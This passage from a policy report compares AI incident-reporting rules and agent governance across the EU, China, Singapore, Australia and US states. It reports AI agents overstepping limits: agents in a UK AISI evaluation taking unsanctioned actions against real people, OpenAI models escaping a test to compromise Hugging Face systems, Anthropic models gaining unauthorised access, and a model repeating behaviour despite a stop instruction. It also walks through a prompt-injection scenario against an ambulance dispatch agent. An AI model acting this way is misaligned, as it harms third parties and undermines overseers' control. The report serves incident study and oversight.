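The Act also does not say whether a company becomes aware of an incident when software raises an alert or when a person reads it. Under the GDPR, the European authorities look for reasonable certainty that a breach has occurred. Because most alerts may be false, the same approach would make sense here, provided that the company checks alerts promptly.

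After receiving a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the draft, the provider should answer the authority's messages within 24 hours.

### Reporting deadlines under other rules

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI systems, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed reporting laws for frontier developers. The table compares the main duties, some of which apply whether or not an organisation uses AI.

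| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a serious cyber security breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
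| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours | State office within the Department of Financial Services |
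| GDPR | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| China's cyber security incident reporting measures | Incident above set thresholds for harm | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority |

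The American reporting triggers are the narrowest. California's "critical safety incidents" are mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

China's measures have been in force since November 2025 and cover harm from software defects as well as attacks, so an agent that destroyed a company's records by mistake could trigger a report. The thresholds include direct losses above 5 million yuan and leaks of more than a million people's data, so most office errors fall below them.

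The Code's deadlines supplement the binding duty in Article 55, which requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadline. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that reassurance, a developer's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible.

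A very short deadline produces a first report with little detail. After four hours, a company may know that an agent deleted files but not why. After 15 days it will know more, but other companies may have suffered the same failure by then. Requiring a brief early warning followed by a full report addresses both problems. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cyber security already does this, with an early warning due within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

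### How one event starts several clocks

Suppose an attacker plants hidden instructions in a road notice that the ambulance service's dispatch agent reads. The agent sends callers' medical details to an outside address and marks a road as closed, and a patient dies because of the delay. The ambulance service discovers this at 09:00 on a Monday and tells the agent's provider at once.

| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | Rules |
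|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Ambulance service | National cyber incident team or authority | NIS2, if it covers the service |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Provider | National cyber incident team and the EU's cyber security agency | Cyber Resilience Act, if the agent is a product under that law |
| Thursday, 09:00 | Ambulance service | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| Thursday of the following week | Provider | Market surveillance authority | AI Act, because of the death |

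The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If the model contributed to the death and its developer has signed the Code, the developer also has ten days to tell the AI Office.

The provider and the ambulance service probably each hold facts the other needs. They should keep a shared timeline that separates what they know from what they suspect, so their reports don't contradict each other. The privacy report also cannot be delayed for the investigation into the death, even though both may depend on the same log.

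To reduce duplicate reporting, Article 73(9) of the AI Act requires providers of Annex III systems who already have equivalent reporting duties to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this to AI systems that manage critical infrastructure such as water, gas and electricity, because NIS2 and the EU's directive on critical entities cover those sectors. But the exemption depends on the provider's own duties, and a software company that sells an agent to a power station may have none. Under the draft's broad reading, the authority could then receive no report from the company that knows the agent best.

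The Commission promised to explain later how the AI Act's reports fit with those under other laws. In November 2025, it proposed a single portal for several kinds of EU incident report and an extension of the GDPR's deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours. The portal would save companies work, although they would still have to provide the information each law requires.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

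The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for AI incident reports in February 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model and the system's task. Using the framework is voluntary, and it is meant to let countries compare incidents recorded under different laws. According to the Commission's draft, reporting under the AI Act is intended to align with the framework wherever possible.

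The OECD's definitions suit agents well. An incident may be a series of events and may involve "one or more AI systems", so if agents jointly approve a wrong payment, that could count as one incident. The OECD also defines an AI hazard as an event that could have caused harm but did not, which covers near misses.

The framework's fields are less suitable. A reporter can describe a system's task and level of autonomy, but has no dedicated fields for the delegation chain, the tool calls, who approved the action or whether anyone reversed it. Those details must go in a free-text description, where they are hard to search or count. Adding an optional field for each would let authorities count, for example, the incidents that began with a compromised tool.

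### The UK test incident as an investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the fullest accounts of an agent incident. In July 2026, agents in one of its cyber security evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 to 28 July | The unsanctioned actions take place |
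| 28 July | Security monitoring flags unusual data transfers, and AISI contains the incident |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its incident report |
| 23 October | AISI and the model's developer, Anthropic, publish separate analyses |

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI's general security monitoring caught it after the fact, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Organisations should therefore measure response time from the first harmful action as well as from the first alert.

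AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. It reported in August that it had found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect. AISI (2026) stated more firmly in October that no real-world harm was caused. The investigation also established that no agent had tried to break out of the sealed test environment, which mattered because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Stopping the runs did not remove what the agents had left online, so AISI worked with GitHub, the software hosting service, to delete it and notify the users involved.

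AISI's explanation resembles the result of a CAST analysis, because AISI attributes the incident partly to the model and partly to a difficult and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet access, inadequate monitoring and the lack of an explicit instruction against what the model did.

Replaying the scenario let investigators test whether the model acted as it did because it lacked information about whom its actions would affect. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and added evidence that the people were real. With each edited summary, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating every tool's response, and also asked it directly whether the action would be harmful.

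The added evidence changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, even after 16 edits, so missing information did not fully explain the behaviour. Investigators who question an agent after an incident may therefore learn little about what it would do if it resumed the task. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction to stop, the behaviour still recurred in 3 of 25 replays. A company that responds to an incident only by adding a sentence to its agent's instructions should replay the incident many times to check whether the correction works.

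Replay has limits. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded one newer model from this experiment because it too often recognised the simulation. They also had access to the models' full written reasoning and cooperation from Anthropic, which an ordinary deployer would lack. AISI and Anthropic are sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

AISI's report does not mention any legal duty to report, and probably none applied. The UK has no equivalent of Article 73, which would not cover a test of this kind anyway. Whether Article 55 required Anthropic to report is less certain, but the attempts failed, and most of the serious incidents that developers must report involve actual harm. AISI still published its first report within a week, faster than the AI Act's 15-day limit.

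### Near misses and incidents nobody finds

In a more harmful incident the same month, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. They argue that the AI Act made it reportable but may not cover future incidents.

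Requiring reports only when harm occurs, and not when it is attempted, makes legal sense but loses useful information. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt, and no technical barrier would reliably have done so. An almost identical attempt could succeed elsewhere the next day, and the duty to report would begin only then.

Reporting every near miss individually would be impractical. In the earlier monitoring example, one organisation's software correctly flagged nine harmful tool calls a day. If 1,000 organisations had similar agents, authorities would receive more than three million reports a year. A better rule would require individual reports when only luck or the last safeguard prevented serious harm, and periodic totals for the rest.

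Authorities can also request information themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Such requests help after incidents become public, but authorities can hardly ask about incidents that nobody has noticed.

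A company can miss incidents when it searches its own records. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber security tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case dating from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no others as serious.

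In the fourth case, a reporting deadline that runs from awareness could not have started for seven months. Such deadlines also give companies an incentive to look less carefully, because they will then have fewer incidents to report. The AI Act's post-market monitoring duty counters this incentive for high-risk agents. Authorities could reinforce the duty by asking companies how they search for incidents, since a report of zero incidents means little if the company has not looked.

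## One recruitment agent under five governance approaches

Governments have taken five broad approaches to agents, each based on a different idea of how harm arises. The EU regulates agents as products. Its AI Act follows the logic of its older safety laws for goods such as lifts and machinery, which require the company selling a product to show that it is safe because customers can't easily check for themselves. Singapore's IMDA publishes a voluntary model framework, which it calls a "living document". It expects organisations to adopt agents more confidently if they know how to manage the risks.

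China's government wants agents used throughout the economy, so it plans strict controls for sensitive sectors and light ones elsewhere, along with technical guidelines. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies treat an agent as an IT system that attackers may exploit and that may behave unexpectedly. Their cyber security guidance puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws for frontier developers, on the theory that a company will take more care over catastrophic risks if it has to publish its safety plans.

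The approaches share much of their technical content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies ten principles for managing agents, such as traceable identity, interruptibility and human oversight, and relates each to governance in jurisdictions including the US, China, Singapore and the EU. The approaches differ much more in who must act and the consequences of failing to do so, as an invented case shows.

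### The case and its assumptions

Suppose a private employer with offices in Frankfurt, Singapore, Shanghai, Sydney and San Francisco buys a recruitment agent from a software company. The software company built the agent on another developer's frontier model and first released it in January 2028. The agent reads applications, queries an outside background-check tool and books interviews with the applicants it selects. It rejects the others without asking a recruiter.

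On Monday 6 March 2028, the software company switches the agent to a new version of the model. The background-check tool returns more records for older people, who have usually had more jobs and addresses. The old model was not affected by this difference, but the new one treats a long report as a warning sign. Over the next three weeks, at each office, 150 people over 50 apply and the agent rejects 128 of them, or 85%. Before the update, it rejected about half. A recruiter notices the problem on 27 March.

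The date matters because the EU's high-risk duties for recruitment start on 2 December 2027. The other rules are assumed to remain as they were in December 2026, apart from changes already scheduled. If this had happened in Frankfurt in December 2026, the rejected applicants would have had to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

The employer needed far less than three weeks to detect the fault. Each office receives about ten applications a day from people over 50, so by the end of the second day the agent would have rejected about 17 of the first 20. If its rejection rate were still 50%, 17 or more rejections would occur by chance only about once in 780 times. A simple daily comparison of rejection rates by age would probably have revealed the fault within the first week.

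### Frankfurt: product-safety law

Before launch, the software company, as provider, would have had to assess the risk of discrimination, check its test data for bias, document the agent and register it. Nannini and colleagues call bias management critical for recruitment agents, and one of the draft harmonised standards, prEN 18283, covers only that. The employer would have had to assign competent people to oversee the agent, but would not have needed a fundamental rights impact assessment because it is a private company.

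Under the AI Act, the agent would have needed an automatic log, kept for at least six months. But the Act lets the provider decide most of what goes in it, so the log might not have shown that the new model penalised long background reports.

The software company would also have had to monitor the agent's performance after release. A planned switch of models would not have needed a new conformity assessment, but the agent would still have had to comply after the switch. A test of overall accuracy could easily have missed the fault if most applicants were under 50.

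Once the recruiter noticed, the employer would have had to suspend the agent and inform the software company and the authority. Age discrimination can breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the software company might have had to report a serious incident by 11 April, 15 days after it became aware. The Commission's draft guidance covers only large-scale interference with rights, so 128 rejections at one office might not qualify, though rejections from the same update at 200 customers probably would.

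The software company would be mainly responsible, and the employer would be responsible for its own duties. An authority could fine either one. Applicants could also bring claims under discrimination law, and Article 22 of the GDPR restricts rejections that no person has reviewed.

### Singapore: a voluntary framework

IMDA names hiring decisions as an area where agents may act unfairly, and advises human approval for final decisions in high-risk domains. The employer would have gone against this advice on the first day by letting the agent reject applicants on its own.

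IMDA also recommends that organisations divide responsibility among senior decision makers, product teams, cyber security staff and users. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore has divided responsibility in a similar way for agents that draft internal reports. One team watches for model changes and manages updates, so the agents' users do not have to. If the employer had given somebody that job, and its contract had required notice of updates, that person would have known about the new model on 6 March. IMDA would then have advised a full governance review.

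The recommended log would record tool calls and the model's reasoning, so it should show the long background report and what the agent appeared to conclude from it.

IMDA's advice on transparency might have shortened the three weeks. IMDA recommends telling people at the start that they are dealing with an agent, and giving them a human contact if they are dissatisfied with a decision. A complaint from a 55-year-old applicant could then have reached someone able to investigate. Once the problem is discovered, the employer should pause the agent and return to its risk assessment. Recruiters would then have to read applications themselves, and IMDA warns that staff can lose such skills when agents take over basic work.

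IMDA considers the employer accountable, but no penalty applies for ignoring the framework. The pressure would come from contracts, reputation and other laws.

### Shanghai: state-directed tiers

In Shanghai, the employer would first need to find out whether regulators consider recruitment sensitive. If they treated it as ordinary office work, the employer would mainly assess itself. Geopolitechs expects an ordinary office agent to need user authorisation, privacy protection, logging and company controls. If they considered it sensitive, the agent could need filing and testing before launch, and regulators could arrange a recall after launch.

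The final say that the Implementation Opinions reserve for users would not help the applicants, because the user in this case is the employer.

The government plans to explore blockchain and similar technologies for traceability in key uses. Until it turns that plan into rules, the firmest duty is to keep network logs for six months, and these would probably not show how the agent interpreted a background report. Technical guidelines from the standards committee TC260 would help the employer deploy and operate the agent securely, but this agent's failure involved no security breach.

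Once discovered, the case would fall well below the thresholds for reporting a cyber security incident. However, the Opinions propose a voluntary credit evaluation system run by industry organisations, with lawful disciplinary action against companies that conceal defects. A software company that restored the old model without telling anyone could lose its good standing. It remains unsettled who would be accountable to the rejected applicants.

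### Sydney: cyber security guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would probably have advised against using the agent. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and this one handles personal histories and can keep people from getting a job. If the employer used it anyway, the agencies would want a person to approve high-impact actions, which should include rejections, and the employer to verify the background-check tool before connecting it.

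The agencies' recommended log, the most detailed of the five, would let investigators compare how the old and new models handled similar reports. They also advise monitoring an agent's outputs for bias and data drift, and using several independent monitoring systems to check one another. The agencies do not explain how to compare results between age groups.

After discovery, the employer could switch the agent back to the old model. An investigation of the whole system, as the agencies recommend, might find that the tool had worked correctly and that nobody had tested its reports with the new model. Neither step would help the 128 people already rejected, so the employer would also have to reconsider their applications.

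The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies. They impose no penalty for ignoring this advice, though a government customer or an insurer could ask whether the employer had followed it.

### San Francisco: disclosure by frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53 would apply only to the model's developer. The developer would have had to publish a transparency report for the new model and, if it was large enough, a safety framework. Neither document would have had to cover age bias, which is not a catastrophic risk under the law. The law places no logging or monitoring duty on the employer or the software company, and the rejections would not count as a critical safety incident. California can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a developer that breaks the law's requirements. New York's and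 Illinois's frontier laws would not help the applicants either.

The applicants could instead bring a claim under federal law, which prohibits age discrimination against people aged 40 or over, whether a person or software rejects them. They would have to prove their case with whatever records the companies had kept. The San Francisco office could consult the six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released on 1 May 2026.

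### Where the outcomes differ most

| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework | China's tiers and guidelines | Six agencies' guidance | US frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Provider must assess risks, check for bias, document and register the agent | Employer should test the whole workflow and require human approval | Self-assessment, or filing and testing if hiring is sensitive | Avoid this use, or require human approval | Model developer must publish safety information |
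| Log | Automatic, kept for at least six months; provider chooses most contents | Tool calls, user exchanges and reasoning | Network logs for six months; better traceability planned | Prompts, tool replies, reasoning and actions | No duty for this agent |
| Monitoring | Provider must track performance; employer must follow its instructions | Full review after the model update, plus alerts and audits | Early-warning systems planned | Continuous, including for bias | No duty for this agent |
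| After discovery | Suspend use and inform the authority; possible incident report within 15 days | Pause the agent and reassess | Recall possible if hiring is sensitive | Restore the old version and investigate | No incident report |
| Who answers | Mainly the software company | The employer | Not yet settled | Whoever the employer's policies name | Model developer, for its disclosures only |
| Pressure | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Contracts and reputation | Future rules, platforms and credit evaluation | Customers and insurers | Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure law |

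The approaches differ most in how much weight they give the applicants' loss. The AI Act requires the software company to consider that loss and lets an authority punish the company if it doesn't. IMDA and the six agencies treat bias as one of the risks an employer should manage, and the frontier laws do not cover it.

The approaches also place responsibility on different companies. The EU puts most of it on the software company, which chose the new model and could have tested it for all its customers at once. Singapore puts it on the employer, which can see the rejected applicants' files but may not know that the model has changed. Each company has only part of the information needed to find the fault, so both approaches depend on the two companies sharing what they know.

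None of the five approaches sets a deadline for noticing a problem, so an employer could miss this one for three weeks without the delay itself breaking a rule.

A different failure would change the comparison. The six agencies' advice would have been the most useful of the five if an attacker had used the background-check tool to steal applicants' files, and the frontier laws would have mattered most if the same model had helped someone attack a hospital.

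### How 24 countries score

Qiao and colleagues compare countries' readiness to govern frontier AI, including agents. They reviewed public evidence up to 31 August 2026 from 24 countries, 13 of them high-income. For each country they answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an official channel exists for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The tiers, from highest to lowest, are S, A, B, C and D. Qiao and colleagues count S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

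Four of the indicators bear closely on the duties in the recruitment case.

| Indicator | What a country needs for tier A | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | An official body responsible for monitoring, a risk report, and either regular reports or warnings | About two-thirds |
| Registration and auditing | A public register of AI systems or algorithms, and at least one audit or inspection since 2024 | Among the weaker areas |
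| Agent permissions and traceability | An official document on agents, limits on permissions or human oversight, and official action on a specific product | About one-third |
| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and at least one incident handled | About one-quarter |

These results suggest that governments are better at watching for AI risks in general than at controlling or investigating particular systems. But they don't show much about what would happen to the applicants, because "risk monitoring" concerns official bodies and their reports. A country could reach the top tier even if its employers never compared rejection rates.

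The scoring also puts a country in tier B for agents if it has one official document that sets governance requirements for them, even if following it is voluntary. A country with no such document can reach only tier C, even if a binding law divides responsibility among developers, deployers and users. On auditing, a country that legally requires logs but has no register of systems also reaches only tier C. Under the logging criterion, a law that applies in 2027 counts the same as one that applies today.

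Qiao and colleagues address some of these limits by requiring records of enforcement or other action before they treat a rule as implemented, and by publishing no overall scores or rankings. They also note that "no" means only that they found no evidence, which may disadvantage countries that publish little. However, they count both an investigation and an official warning about one agent product as action. The scores are therefore better for finding missing institutions than for judging how well a country would handle a case like this one.

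### The case for binding rules

The recruitment case favours binding rules because the people harmed are applicants who did not choose the agent, cannot change its contract and may not know why it rejected them. The employer may hardly notice its own loss, since it still fills its vacancies. Commercial pressure works much better when an agent pays the wrong invoice, because the company that bought the agent loses the money.

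If the law requires every provider to keep logs and technical documentation, an applicant's chance of finding out what happened also depends less on the provider's goodwill and on which agent the employer bought. Staufer and colleagues' index of agents showed that companies have so far disclosed little voluntarily.

Enforcement matters because companies do not always use the methods they already have. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argue that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Comparing rejection rates is one existing method that needs no new research. A law gives companies an incentive to use such methods only if they expect someone to enforce it. South Korea, for example, has delayed fines under a law that already covers hiring.

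### The case for guidance

The strongest evidence for guidance is how quickly it can be revised. Singapore revised its framework 118 days after launching it. Baker McKenzie reports that the revision added recommendations on managing changes so that small modifications do not cause large failures. This advice fits the recruitment case better than any other.

The EU took eight months to change the AI Act's dates and finished six days before the original deadline for recruitment agents. By the new deadline, the Act will have been in force for 40 months without imposing its high-risk duties on any recruitment agent. Nannini and colleagues also cite research finding that agents that adapt and delegate strain the Act's assumptions that products are separate, risks are stable and roles are fixed.

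Singapore can revise its framework quickly partly because compliance is voluntary. A law that changed every four months would force companies to keep rewriting their documentation and courts to keep adjusting to new rules.

Voluntary guidance is also easier for small firms to follow, because they can choose measures that suit their size. A software company with ten employees may struggle to pay for the testing, documentation and monitoring that the AI Act will require. The EU offers smaller companies simplified documentation and lower maximum fines, but the cost of compliance is unknown because the duties have not started. Losing a job harms an applicant just as much when the agent's provider is small, so a small firm's costs justify simpler paperwork more than weaker protection. Voluntary guidance can also be unfair to careful small firms, which pay for safeguards that their competitors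 skip.

For decisions about people's jobs, the arguments for binding rules are stronger. The basic duties to keep a usable record, check different groups' results after a model change, and tell someone when the agent fails are unlikely to become outdated within a few years. The best statistical test or alert threshold may well change, so it belongs in guidance or technical standards that experts can revise quickly. The risk of this division is that late standards can delay the duties themselves, as they helped to do in the EU.
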